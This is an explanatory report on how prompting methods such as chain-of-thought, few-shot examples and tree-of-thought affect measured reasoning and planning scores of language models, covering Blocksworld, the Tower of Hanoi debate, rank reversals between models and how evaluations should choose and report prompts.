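Researchers usually measure the gain from chain-of-thought by subtracting a model's accuracy with direct prompting from its accuracy with chain-of-thought prompting. If the model also reasons in its "direct" answer, the measured gain is too small. Ariel and colleagues measured this problem in November 2026 with 29 downloadable models of up to 35 billion parameters, all with thinking mode off. Each model answered the same questions with a chain-of-thought prompt, with a prompt requesting a direct answer, and with a forced direct answer. To force a direct answer, the researchers wrote the beginning of the answer and let the model add at most 16 tokens.

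They averaged the results over 24 prompt templates and counted a requested answer as long if it had more than 16 tokens. On both GSM8K and MATH-500, 43% of requested answers were long, compared with 32% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of logic and language tasks. When the researchers forbade showing any working "under any circumstances", a third of the answers on GSM8K were still long. Length is only a rough sign of reasoning. A language model used to check a sample of the answers found a reasoning step in 63% of the long ones on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard, but in at most 1% of the short ones.

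The effect was large for Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's commercial flagship, which they also ran with reasoning off. On MATH-500, it gained 2.7 points from chain-of-thought over its requested answers and 16.0 points over its forced ones. Its requested answers were long 79% of the time. If long answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought and short ones only as accurate as forced answers, then

gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced answers

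where w is the share of long answers. For Qwen4-Max this gives 0.21 × 16.0 ≈ 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7, so the long answers explain most of the difference.

Because some models reason unprompted much more than others, the choice of baseline can change which model seems to benefit more. Here is a made-up example:

| | Forced | Requested | Chain-of-thought | Gain over forced | Gain over requested |
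|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 25% | 60% | 40 points | 35 points |
| Model B | 22% | 50% | 70% | 48 points | 20 points |

Model B is more accurate in all three conditions, but it gains more than model A by one measure and less by the other. In the real data, switching the baseline reversed the order of gains for 20% of model pairs on GSM8K, 21% on MATH-500 and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard. Some of these pairs had nearly equal gains, but the order also changed for 50 of the 314 MATH-500 pairs whose gains differed by more than five points under both baselines. Switching between two prompt templates reversed the order for only 4% to 8% of pairs.

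Whether few-shot prompting seemed to help also depended on the baseline. Five solved examples that showed only the answers lowered GSM8K accuracy by an average of 5.67 points when the researchers requested a direct answer, but raised it by 2.87 points when they forced one. When a direct answer was only requested, the examples cut the share of long responses from 43.7% to 4.0%, so they mostly stopped models from reasoning. The same effect may explain why eight of ten models did worse on PlanBench with an example than without one, although PlanBench involves a different kind of task.

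On BIG-Bench Hard, the same kind of examples raised the score for requested answers by 21.72 points under strict scoring, but by only 1.42 points when the scoring program also accepted correct answers in other formats, so the examples had mostly taught the models to use the answer box.

Even whether the common claim that chain-of-thought helps larger models more held up depended on the baseline. On MATH-500, the claim held in seven of eight model series with requested answers, but in only four with forced answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, it held in six series with requested answers and in all eight with forced answers.

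The right baseline depends on the purpose. Someone who plans to ask a model for short answers should measure gains against its accuracy when asked to answer directly. Forcing a direct answer by starting the model's reply removes the written reasoning, but it can also change the model's behaviour in other ways. One Qwen model rarely wrote any working on MATH-500, yet it got 36.2% right when asked for a direct answer and 50.7% when forced to give one.

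The three main tests cover mathematics, logic and language, and the fourth is HotpotQA. None of the four requires a plan. The reversals are also in the models' gains, not their accuracy.

### Can reasoning models solve planning problems?

In 2024, o1-preview solved 98% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems in PlanBench, which have at most five blocks. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 newly generated, much harder problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The prompt gave the rules in a formal planning language, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. The models could not use tools, and a program checked every plan.

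The researchers also disguised the problems by replacing all the names with random strings. In the table, Scorpion Maidu is a conventional planner that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. It had 30 minutes to solve each problem.

| Problems solved, out of 360 | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
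| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

These results contradict the view that language models cannot plan without outside help. GPT-4 solved almost none of the disguised problems in PlanBench in 2023, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems with the original names and only 14 fewer with random names. Its reasoning shows that it often recognised Blocksworld and three other domains despite the disguise, so memory of similar problems may have helped. But it never recognised the other four domains, and random names reduced the number of problems it solved there by only seven in total.

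On Blocksworld, Gemini's reasoning often followed a simple strategy of putting every block on the table and then building the required towers. Stechly and colleagues had explained this strategy to GPT-4 in the prompt, but Gemini came up with it on its own.

Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training for reasoning is the likely cause of the jump from GPT-4.1, but the models differ in other ways, so the comparison is not a controlled test of reasoning. The language models used far more computation than the planners, which ran on one processor core and typically solved a problem within seconds.

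Other recent scores are harder to interpret. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% to 99% of problems in four PlanBench domains when asked directly for a plan. GPT-5.4 solved between 7% and 49%, an average of about 28%, while the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 77%. GPT-5.4 is unlikely to be that much worse at planning. It may have done little or no reasoning before it answered, in which case the gap reflects its reasoning setting more than its planning ability. On the NATURAL PLAN trip problems, GPT-5.4 scored 5% and Gemini 3 Flash 98%, so the paper's description of NATURAL PLAN as saturated for both models cannot be right for trips.

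### Does reasoning improve every part of planning?

A plan can fail because the model loses track of the state or because it misjudges what is possible later. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, from July 2026, argues that these failures involve two distinct abilities. Operational reasoning covers which actions are legal and what they change. Structural enumeration covers which situations are reachable and what every successful plan must pass through.

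The researchers fitted a statistical model to the answers of 11 downloadable models. It gives each language model two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and each question two difficulties, b₁ and b₂. The probability of a correct answer is

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Suppose a model's first ability exceeds the difficulty by 2 and its second falls short by 2. The two factors are 0.88 and 0.12, so the model has about a 10% chance of answering correctly. If strength in one ability could make up for weakness in the other, the chance would be 50%.

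In this analysis, the thinking condition, whose solved examples also included reasoning, raised the first ability but not the second. The evidence for two separate abilities is modest, since the two-ability model correctly predicted 86.1% of held-out answers, compared with 84.7% for the one-ability model.

In a further experiment, Qwen3.5-27B with thinking on answered 57% of the questions about reachable facts correctly. Accuracy rose to 70% when a planning program supplied a complete list of the reachable facts. It fell to 35% when Qwen had to write its own program to produce the list, mostly because its programs described the problem incorrectly. GPT-4 did well at a similar task in the Thought of Search experiments, but a person pointed out its mistakes.

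Accuracy also depended on the form of the answer. When asked to name an action that could never become possible, models with thinking on were right about 3% of the time. When given four options, they were right 69% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. These models could often recognise a correct answer that they could not produce. The largest had 27 billion parameters, so the strongest models of 2026 may not have the same weakness.

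### Does the Tower of Hanoi test planning or output length?

In June 2025, a paper from Apple started a public argument about whether reasoning models really reason. Much of the argument concerned the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the shortest solution.

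Shojaee and colleagues gave models this puzzle and three others in increasing sizes. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. On small puzzles, the models without thinking did as well or better and used fewer tokens. Thinking helped on medium-sized puzzles, and on large ones accuracy fell to zero either way. In the Tower of Hanoi, reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. They also used fewer thinking tokens as they approached the point of failure, although they had not reached their token limit. Supplying a correct procedure in the prompt did not help.

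Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the test had mistaken a limit on output length for a failure to reason. The models had to list every move, at about ten tokens each. A solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves, which would take about 330,000 tokens, but the models could output at most 64,000. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models did very well, though in only a few trials.

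The token limit cannot explain the failures at eight disks, since 255 moves take only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models stop early because the list is getting long. Some outputs did break off with a remark to that effect. But in a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move with eight disks typically came after about 40 moves. A model that only stopped early would have left a correct but unfinished list. The program is also weak evidence, because code for this puzzle appears in many textbooks and a model could reproduce it from memory.

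In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the problem of length by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently at about eight disks, and they concluded that output length was not the main obstacle. However, splitting the list into short requests does not reduce the number of moves, and one mistake still ruins the solution.

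Even rare mistakes produce a sudden collapse in this puzzle. If every move has the same independent chance of being correct, the chance of a perfect solution is:

| Disks | Moves | 99% correct per move | 99.9% correct per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gives evidence for this explanation. In its version of the puzzle, models wrote only the first moves of a ten-disk solution, and the researchers varied the number of moves requested. Accuracy collapsed as that number grew, in a pattern consistent with small random errors accumulating.

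However, the error rate per move seems to rise with the number of disks, perhaps because the positions are harder to keep track of. If the first mistake with eight disks comes after about 40 moves on average, the error rate is roughly 2.5% per move. At that rate, a model would solve the five-disk puzzle less than half the time, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. Claude also made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with ten.

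The Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of planning because a player who knows a simple rule can solve it without searching. On every other move, the player moves the smallest disk to the next peg, always in the same direction. In between, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. A long list of moves therefore tests whether a model can follow a procedure for a long time without a mistake. Some tasks need that ability, but it is different from finding a plan. *LEAD* (2026) uses a more informative format in which the model writes the resulting position after every move, so a program can tell whether the model chose the wrong move or misjudged a move's effect.

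In another puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Lawsen pointed out that six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat with three seats, but the original test counted every failure on these cases against the models. Shojaee and colleagues then restricted the analysis to smaller groups, and noted that models mostly failed from three pairs onward, even though three pairs need only 11 crossings.

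Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could bring 100 pairs across a river in a boat with four seats, but struggled with five pairs and three seats. The larger puzzle is easier because the model can repeat a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. The length of a solution is therefore a bad measure of how hard it is to find.

In the Blocksworld test, the prompt asked for the fewest possible moves, although the checker accepted any valid solution. Lawsen argues that this made the models attempt a harder problem than necessary. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy also depended heavily on the sampling setting, collapsing at four blocks when the model always picked the most probable token, but only at 30 blocks when it sampled at random.

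Corrêa and colleagues later asked models for any valid plan, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of their 45 Blocksworld problems. In another domain, GPT-5 wrote a correct plan of 1,729 steps, so long solutions are no longer a general barrier for reasoning models.

### Do the old methods still help?

Telling a reasoning model to think step by step seems to add little. In a 2025 comparison cited by Ariel and colleagues, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues asked every question 25 times and found that chain-of-thought prompts helped ordinary models, especially older and smaller ones, but had negligible benefit for reasoning models. The reasoning models in that comparison reason whether or not the prompt asks them to, so the result shows that the instruction is redundant, not that reasoning is useless.

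According to the same list, DeepSeek found in 2025 that including solved examples in the prompt consistently made R1 perform worse, and recommended describing the problem without them. Examples may not always have this effect, since Corrêa and colleagues got strong results with two in every prompt, but they did not test the models without examples.

On easy mathematics, a chain-of-thought prompt can replace thinking mode. Ariel and colleagues compared the two on eight models, seven of them from the Qwen family. On GSM8K, the models averaged 95.5% with a chain-of-thought prompt and thinking off, and 84.6% with thinking on. But thinking mode lost points when a model ran past the limit of 30,720 tokens, which happened in 11.4% of thinking-mode answers. On MATH-500, the models that rarely hit the limit scored higher with thinking mode than with the prompt.

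The few tests of tree search with reasoning models use small models. Qwen3 14B did much better on Blocksworld inside Hamm and Ajanovic's tree search than with thinking alone, though the two tests may not have used the same problems. *PlanU* (2025) reports that tree-of-thought beat chain-of-thought on Blocksworld with an 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

The July 2026 planning study tried something similar to a tree search, but had the model run it. With thinking on, the model kept files of states to explore, states it had visited, dead ends and possible answers. On 800 questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 47.8% with direct prompting, 62.0% with thinking and 53.6% with thinking plus the files. Of the eight models that could use the files properly, seven did no better with them than with thinking alone. The researchers suspect that the bookkeeping, which a program handles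 in a tree-of-thought search, was a burden for models of this size.

A simpler addition is to let the model check its answer and try again. When Iacobacci and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B 4,000 thinking tokens per problem, it solved 14 of 30 competition problems in one attempt. It solved 20 when a second call judged the answer and the model tried again if the answer was judged wrong. A single attempt with 8,000 tokens, about the most that two attempts would use, solved 17. The extra thinking accounts for part of the improvement, and the remaining difference of three problems is too small to show that the check helped.

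## Can the prompting method change which model ranks first?

Yes, and this has happened on both planning problems and ordinary reasoning tests. But many published ranking changes involve models whose scores were already too close to tell apart, and the clear cases on planning problems date from 2024.

### When do two models swap places?

Write S(model, method) for a model's score on a fixed set of problems under a given elicitation method. A model's gain from switching methods is S(model, method 2) − S(model, method 1). If model A leads model B under method 1, then

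A's lead under method 2 = A's lead under method 1 + A's gain − B's gain

Suppose model A outscores model B, and a different prompting method raises both scores. The gap changes if one model gains more than the other, but the order reverses only if B's gain exceeds A's by more than A's original lead. Ariel and colleagues found that switching baselines changed which model gained more, but that alone does not show that the ranking reversed.

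Yao and colleagues ran both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on two of their tasks:

| Task | Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | Direct prompting | 7.3% | 6% | 1.3 points |
| Game of 24 | Chain-of-thought | 4% | 3% | 1 point |
| Game of 24 | Tree-of-thought | 74% | 19% | 55 points |
| Creative writing (out of 10) | Direct prompting | 6.19 | 4.47 | 1.72 |
| Creative writing (out of 10) | Chain-of-thought | 6.93 | 5.16 | 1.77 |
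| Creative writing (out of 10) | Tree-of-thought | 7.56 | 6.62 | 0.94 |

GPT-4 comes first in every row, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the prompting method. In creative writing, chain-of-thought raises both models' scores by about 0.7, so the gap hardly changes. Tree-of-thought then helps GPT-3.5 more and nearly halves the gap. On the Game of 24, tree-of-thought helps GPT-4 more. The two models score about the same there with chain-of-thought, but GPT-4 scores nearly four times as high as GPT-3.5 with tree-of-thought.

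The one-point lead is uninformative because both models failed almost every game, and any two models that score near 0% or near 100% will have similar scores.

The 55-point lead has a different problem, because the two models did not get quite the same prompts. The original propose prompt had one solved example, but Yao and colleagues had to give GPT-3.5 three to make the search work. With one example, the gap would presumably have been even larger. "The same method" can mean identical prompts or an equal effort to get each model working, and these two approaches can give different results.

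### Comparing models under different methods

GPT-3.5 with tree-of-thought scored 6.62 in creative writing, more than GPT-4's 6.19 with direct prompting. A leaderboard that listed only those two results would rank GPT-3.5 first, although GPT-4 scored higher whenever both models used the same method. With GPT-4, tree-of-thought also generated more than four times as many tokens per passage as direct prompting.

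On Blocksworld, LLaMA-33B using Hao and colleagues' search program beat GPT-4 writing a single plan. This is a fair comparison of two complete systems, but it doesn't show that LLaMA-33B plans better than GPT-4. Bohnet and colleagues found that smaller open models using tree-of-thought, Monte Carlo tree search or debate could compete with larger models on planning problems in ordinary English. On travel scheduling, however, the larger models all outperformed the smaller ones once the larger models' prompts had more than four solved examples.

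Reasoning models make such mismatches more common, because evaluators often prompt them differently. In *Inference-Time Computations for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, Parashar, Olson and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on eleven tasks, including Blocksworld, trip planning and a small Rubik's cube. They gave the five ordinary models up to five worked examples with chain-of-thought, and also tried self-consistency and tree-of-thought on them. They gave the reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, only instructions and the required format.

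o1 scored lower than GPT-4o on ProntoQA, the logic test. But the score depended on producing the correct chain of reasoning, and only GPT-4o was given examples of such chains, so the result could reflect the prompts as much as the models. Tree-of-thought also varied among the ordinary models. Most of them rated partial solutions from 1 to 10, while the search with Llama 3.1 8B used token probabilities.

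Parashar and colleagues also found that, on the same logic test, voting among five chains of thought raised the scores of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B but lowered those of Llama 3.1 405B and the two GPT models.

### How much of a ranking is luck?

Before interpreting a swap, an evaluator has to know how far the scores could have moved by chance. Qwen3 14B, for example, solved 23 of 50 Blocksworld problems with thinking on in Hamm and Ajanovic's experiment. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For a success rate p on n problems, its ends are

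(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.46 and n = 50, the interval runs from 33% to 60%. Another model tested on 50 separate problems would have to solve about 33 of them to be clearly ahead. With 600 problems per model, as in PlanBench, a gap of about six points is enough when the scores are near 50%.

A rank reversal requires two such gaps, one in each direction. If two models are equally good, two independent tests will put them in different orders about half the time. Counting swaps without checking the size of the gaps therefore makes rankings look less stable than they are.

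Testing both models on the same problems helps a great deal. Otherwise, one model may simply get an easier set. It also lets the evaluator ignore every problem that both models solve or both fail, since those don't show which model is better. If the models are equally good, each remaining problem is like a coin toss. This is the idea behind McNemar's test. Suppose model A solves 60 of 100 problems and model B solves 50:

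| Solved by both | Only by A | Only by B | By neither | Chance of so uneven a split if the models are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 12 | 2 | 38 | 1.3% |
| 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 20% |

The scores are the same in both rows, but only the first row is good evidence that A is better. Most papers report only the totals, so readers usually can't run this test. The comparisons below that rely on totals treat the two models' results as independent. This usually overstates the uncertainty in the difference between their scores, because models tend to fail on the same problems.

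### Rank reversals on planning problems

The clearest case is Stechly and colleagues' 2024 experiment on building a single tower of blocks, where three of the prompts each put a different model first. GPT-4 Turbo ranked first with no examples, Claude 3 Opus with general Blocksworld examples that showed only plans, and GPT-4 with worked tower examples.

Claude 3 Opus's lead was under three points and could easily be due to chance. But GPT-4 trailed GPT-4 Turbo by 15 points when the prompt had no example and led it by 19 when the prompt included worked steps, and both gaps are more than four times their standard error. GPT-4 was apparently worse at finding a procedure but better at carrying one out. If so, both rankings are correct, because they measure different abilities.

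The other clear case comes from the ten models that Valmeekam and colleagues tested on 600 Blocksworld problems in 2024. Without an example in the prompt, Llama 3.1 405B solved 47 more problems than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but with one example it solved 62 fewer. These gaps are 2.8 and 3.6 times their standard errors, so either is unlikely to be due to chance.

Adding the example changed which model ranked first but little else in the ranking. The same three models filled the top three places under both prompts, and no model moved more than two places. Of the 45 pairs among the ten models, eight reversed order. In six of those eight, the gap between the two models was less than twice its standard error under at least one prompt. One of the other two pairs, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, only just exceeded that threshold.

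More recent evidence is less direct. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, the prompt with specific planning instructions helped the smaller Granite model and hurt the larger one. The gap between them shifted by 9.5 points, enough to reverse a lead smaller than that. In Lesort and colleagues' 2026 chess experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna led Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite by 5.4 points with the original prompt but trailed it by 9.2 points when the prompts included solved puzzles. With 559 puzzles, the first gap is about twice its standard error and the second is more than three times its standard error. Chess puzzles require looking ahead, but they are not planning problems like those in Blocksworld.

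There is little direct evidence on planning. It comes mainly from two Blocksworld experiments by overlapping groups of researchers, on models that are now more than two years old. Neither experiment tested tree-of-thought. Most tree-search experiments on planning use only one or two small models, so they can't show whether tree search would change how the leading models rank.

### Rank reversals on mathematics, science and medicine

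Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, tested six models on seven benchmarks, none of them about planning. They began with standard prompts without chain-of-thought from HELM, a widely used evaluation framework. They then used DSPy, a toolkit for building prompts, in four ways. One put the same instruction into DSPy's template, another added chain-of-thought, and two used automatic methods to find good examples or instructions.

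When each model used its best prompt, the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. This is a weak test of whether the method matters, because the models' best prompts often came from different methods. The researchers also picked those prompts using the test scores themselves, which favours models whose scores vary a lot. And among six models, a single swap between two nearly equal ones counts as a changed ranking.

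Comparing models under the same prompt gives a clearer picture. Each cell shows the two models' scores in the order named:

| Benchmark and models | HELM prompt | Same instruction, DSPy template | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects): o3 Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.1%, 76.3% | 78.4%, 77.7% | 76.2%, 79.7% |
| MedCalc-Bench (medical calculations): o3 Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0%, 21.0% | 33.4%, 20.6% | 34.2%, 35.3% |
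| GSM8K (school mathematics): Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o | 84.0%, 81.1% | 77.3%, 84.6% | 83.1%, 90.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini led Claude by less than a point on 1,000 questions without chain-of-thought prompting, which is effectively a tie. With chain-of-thought, Claude was probably ahead. On MedCalc-Bench, o3 Mini had a clear lead, but the two models tied once the prompt asked for steps. Chain-of-thought probably helped Claude more because o3 Mini is a reasoning model that already works through steps, while Claude ran without its thinking mode.

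On GSM8K, by contrast, the new template reversed the order of Gemini and GPT-4o without chain-of-thought prompting. It lowered Gemini's score by 6.7 points and raised GPT-4o's by 3.5. A reader who compared only the first and last columns would wrongly attribute the reversal to chain-of-thought.

The largest reversal under a shared method involved Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.3 70B, a model about 18 times its size. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen trailed by 20 points with the HELM prompt and led by 12 with MIPROv2, one of the automatic methods. Both gaps are far too large to be chance. But the prompt MIPROv2 chose for Llama was worse than the one it replaced, perhaps because MIPROv2 had only 35 training and 35 validation questions. With ordinary chain-of-thought, Llama was still 2.3 points ahead.

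Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, compared seven downloadable models with zero-shot, chain-of-thought and few-shot chain-of-thought prompts. Every model answered the same 238 questions from each of four tests, again with no planning problems. The biggest changes were on the easier problems in the MATH dataset:

| Model | Zero-shot | Chain-of-thought | Few-shot chain-of-thought |
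|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 69.3% | 64.3% | 57.1% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 63.0% | 66.8% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 58.4% | 57.6% | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 27.7% | 63.9% |

Gemma 4 26B drops from first to last among these four models. Qwen3-8B starts 47.5 points behind it and ends 6.8 points ahead, although the final gap could be due to chance.

The three examples were very easy, such as 7 + 8, so they more likely taught Qwen3-8B to be brief and use the right format than taught it that much mathematics. Replies could be at most 1,024 tokens long and had to end with the answer on a specially marked line. Manik and Wang found direct evidence that another model, Phi-4-Reasoning, had trouble with such requirements. It scored only 1% to 4% on GSM8K because the scoring program could find no final answer in at least 95% of its replies. A more lenient program, which searched the whole reply, found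 the correct answer in about 45% to 51% of cases.

The labels are also misleading on the multiple-choice tests, where the chain-of-thought prompt told models to think step by step but return only a letter. On a set of science questions, allowing a few short steps before the answer raised the average score of four models from 58% to 89%.

An error in the data changed the ranking even more. In the original version of one test, TruthfulQA, the correct answer was option A on all 500 questions. Phi-4-Reasoning came first with 100% in the few-shot condition. After Manik and Wang shuffled the options and corrected the prompt and the scoring, Phi-4-Reasoning got 0.6%, mostly because it again gave no answer the program could read. Gemma 4 26B then came first with 69.8%.

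The top two models still swap places in the corrected overall score, a weighted average of the four tests. Gemma 4 26B leads E4B by 77.6% to 75.1% with zero-shot prompts but trails it by 69.9% to 75.8% with few-shot chain-of-thought. Manik and Wang checked the zero-shot lead by randomly swapping the two models' results on individual questions 20,000 times. A gap that large appeared about 9% of the time, or 44% after a correction for the number of comparisons they made, so the lead could be chance. A rough calculation from their reported uncertainties suggests that E4B's few-shot lead is less likely to be chance.

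The researchers also drew 1,000 random subsets of 238 questions per test, and Gemma 4 26B with a zero-shot prompt had the highest score of any model and prompt combination in 926 of them. The subsets came from the same 500 questions and overlapped heavily, and the MATH questions were identical every time. The result therefore shows that the winner rarely changed with the choice of questions from that set, but not that the same combination would win on a new set.

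### Where rankings stay the same

Averaging over many tests makes rankings much steadier. In Aali and colleagues' data, the six models rank in the same order under all five methods when scores are averaged over the seven benchmarks. Chain-of-thought does narrow some gaps, cutting o3 Mini's lead over Claude from 6.1 points to 3.3 and Llama's lead over Qwen3 4B from 9.4 to 5.0. In Manik and Wang's overall scores, switching between any two of the three methods reverses the order of only one or two of the 21 pairs of models.

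Rewording the questions also leaves most of the ranking unchanged. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, each paraphrased five times by a model. Most models did worse on the paraphrases. But Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks, so fewer than about 5% of pairs of models changed places.

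This experiment kept the elicitation method fixed and changed only the questions, so it provides no direct evidence about chain-of-thought or tree search. A high τ is also easier to reach when the models differ widely, and these models' average scores ranged from 24% to 87%. A high τ is little evidence that first place is stable, because a single swap at the top hardly changes it. The top two models' average scores were only a point apart.

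A model with a large lead usually still ranks first when the prompting method changes. In GTBench, with GPT-3.5 as the opponent, chain-of-thought prompts widened the gap between the best and worst models but didn't change their order. In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the 600 Blocksworld problems in a formal planning language instead of English. With one solved example, GPT-4 solved 75 problems, down from 206 in English, but GPT-3.5 solved only 12. A year later, when the problems used misleading words, adding an example cut the number o1-preview solved from 317 to 247. The best model without reasoning training solved 26.

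## How should an evaluation choose and report its prompting method?

In 2023, GPT-4 solved 7% of a set of Game of 24 puzzles when it gave one direct answer, 49% when a checker could pick from 100 chains of thought, and 74% with tree-of-thought prompting. Any of these could be the right figure to report, depending on what the test is for.

An evaluation that compares models should test them all under the same conditions, because any difference in method could explain a gap in the scores. If the goal is to predict performance in ordinary use, the method should resemble what users do. Someone who types a question into a chatbot usually includes no solved examples and reads one answer.

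A third purpose is to estimate the most a model could do. This matters in tests for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks, because a low score might lead a developer to release a model that someone else can make dangerous with a better prompt. This maximum depends on who is using the model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) considers how skilled different attackers are at elicitation, how well they know the subject and how much computation they have available.

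| Purpose | Prompt | Attempts and checker | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare models | the same for all, or tuned by the same procedure | the same for all | the same for all, ideally at several levels |
| Predict ordinary use | what users would write, with default settings | usually one answer and no checker | what the product allows |
| Estimate the most a model could do | the best one found for each model | whatever an attacker could have | large enough for scores to level off, if affordable |

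### One prompt for all models, or the best for each?

Using the same prompt for every model takes little effort, is easy for others to repeat, and rules out different prompts as the explanation for a gap between two models. But the same prompt can suit one model better than another. In the experiment by Aali and colleagues, a prompt that didn't ask for steps favoured o3 Mini, which reasons without being asked, over Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

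Running every model in the same program can affect them just as unevenly. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models the same tools and budgets on five difficult benchmarks. They compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. Newer models tended to gain less from the split on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, three of the newer models did worse with ten attempts than with one. That result comes from only 12 problems, but giving every model ten short attempts would probably favor the older ones.

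The argument for tuning prompts to each model is that people who build a product around a model will do the same, so a score from an unsuitable prompt is a poor guide to the results they would get. But tuned scores depend partly on how much effort went into the prompts. A developer who spends weeks on prompts for its own model and an afternoon on a competitor's will probably make its own look better.

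Tuning can also fit the prompt to the test. Suppose five prompts would each get 50% right in the long run. On 100 questions, chance typically moves a score by about five points. If the five results were independent, the highest would average about 56%, overstating that prompt's accuracy by six points. Prompts tested on the same questions tend to get the same ones right, so the overstatement would be smaller, but it grows as the evaluator tries more prompts.

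The usual remedy is to tune the prompt on one set of problems and score it on another. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, recommends this in its guidelines and treats a much higher score on the development problems as a sign of overfitting. In planning tests, however, separate problems are not enough. Stechly and colleagues' prompt for building towers contained none of the test problems but included a method for solving all of them. An evaluator who tunes a planning prompt therefore has to decide how much of the solution the prompt may contain.

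One compromise is to give every model the same tuning procedure instead of the same prompt. Aali and colleagues did this with two automatic methods, which ran 16 and 13 trials for each model without using the test questions. The same procedure did not help every model equally, since one method selected a prompt for Llama 3.3 70B that performed worse than the original.

Their averages suggest that simply asking for reasoning often works about as well as automatic prompt optimization. Across all models and benchmarks, accuracy was 61.4% with a plain DSPy prompt, 66.2% when the prompt also asked for reasoning, and 66.3% with the automatic methods. For comparisons on ordinary reasoning tests, a shared prompt that asks for reasoning steps is a good default, and an evaluator can report tuned results beside it. The Blocksworld results suggest that this default is less safe for planning, where the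 right examples can raise accuracy far more than an instruction to reason.

### How much extra training is a better prompt worth?

Ten points on a planning test and ten points on a mathematics test may represent very different improvements. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It expresses the benefit of a method as the amount of extra training computation that would have raised the score equally:

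1. Train a model with an amount of computation C, and measure its score without the method.
2. Measure its score with the method.
3. Estimate C′, the training computation that a model without the method would need to reach the second score.
4. The compute-equivalent gain is C′ / C.

A gain of 5 means that the method helped as much as five times the training computation would have. The definition assumes that developers use the training computation as efficiently as possible in both cases.

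Davidson and colleagues used published results rather than running experiments. They looked for cases in which a small model with the method beat a larger one without it, which usually gives only a lower bound on the gain. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language tasks, the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 did better with solved examples than the 175-billion-parameter version did without them. OpenAI trained both on the same number of tokens, so training computation was proportional to model size, and the gain was more than a factor of 175 / 6.7 ≈ 26.

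These are some of their estimates from December 2023:

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Test | Computation per answer, compared with the basic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | about 2 | two question-answering tests | 5 to 50 times |
| Few-shot prompting | more than 26 | SuperGLUE | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain-of-thought | about 9 | GSM8K | up to 10 times |
| Chain-of-thought | more than 67 | joining the last letters of words | up to 10 times |
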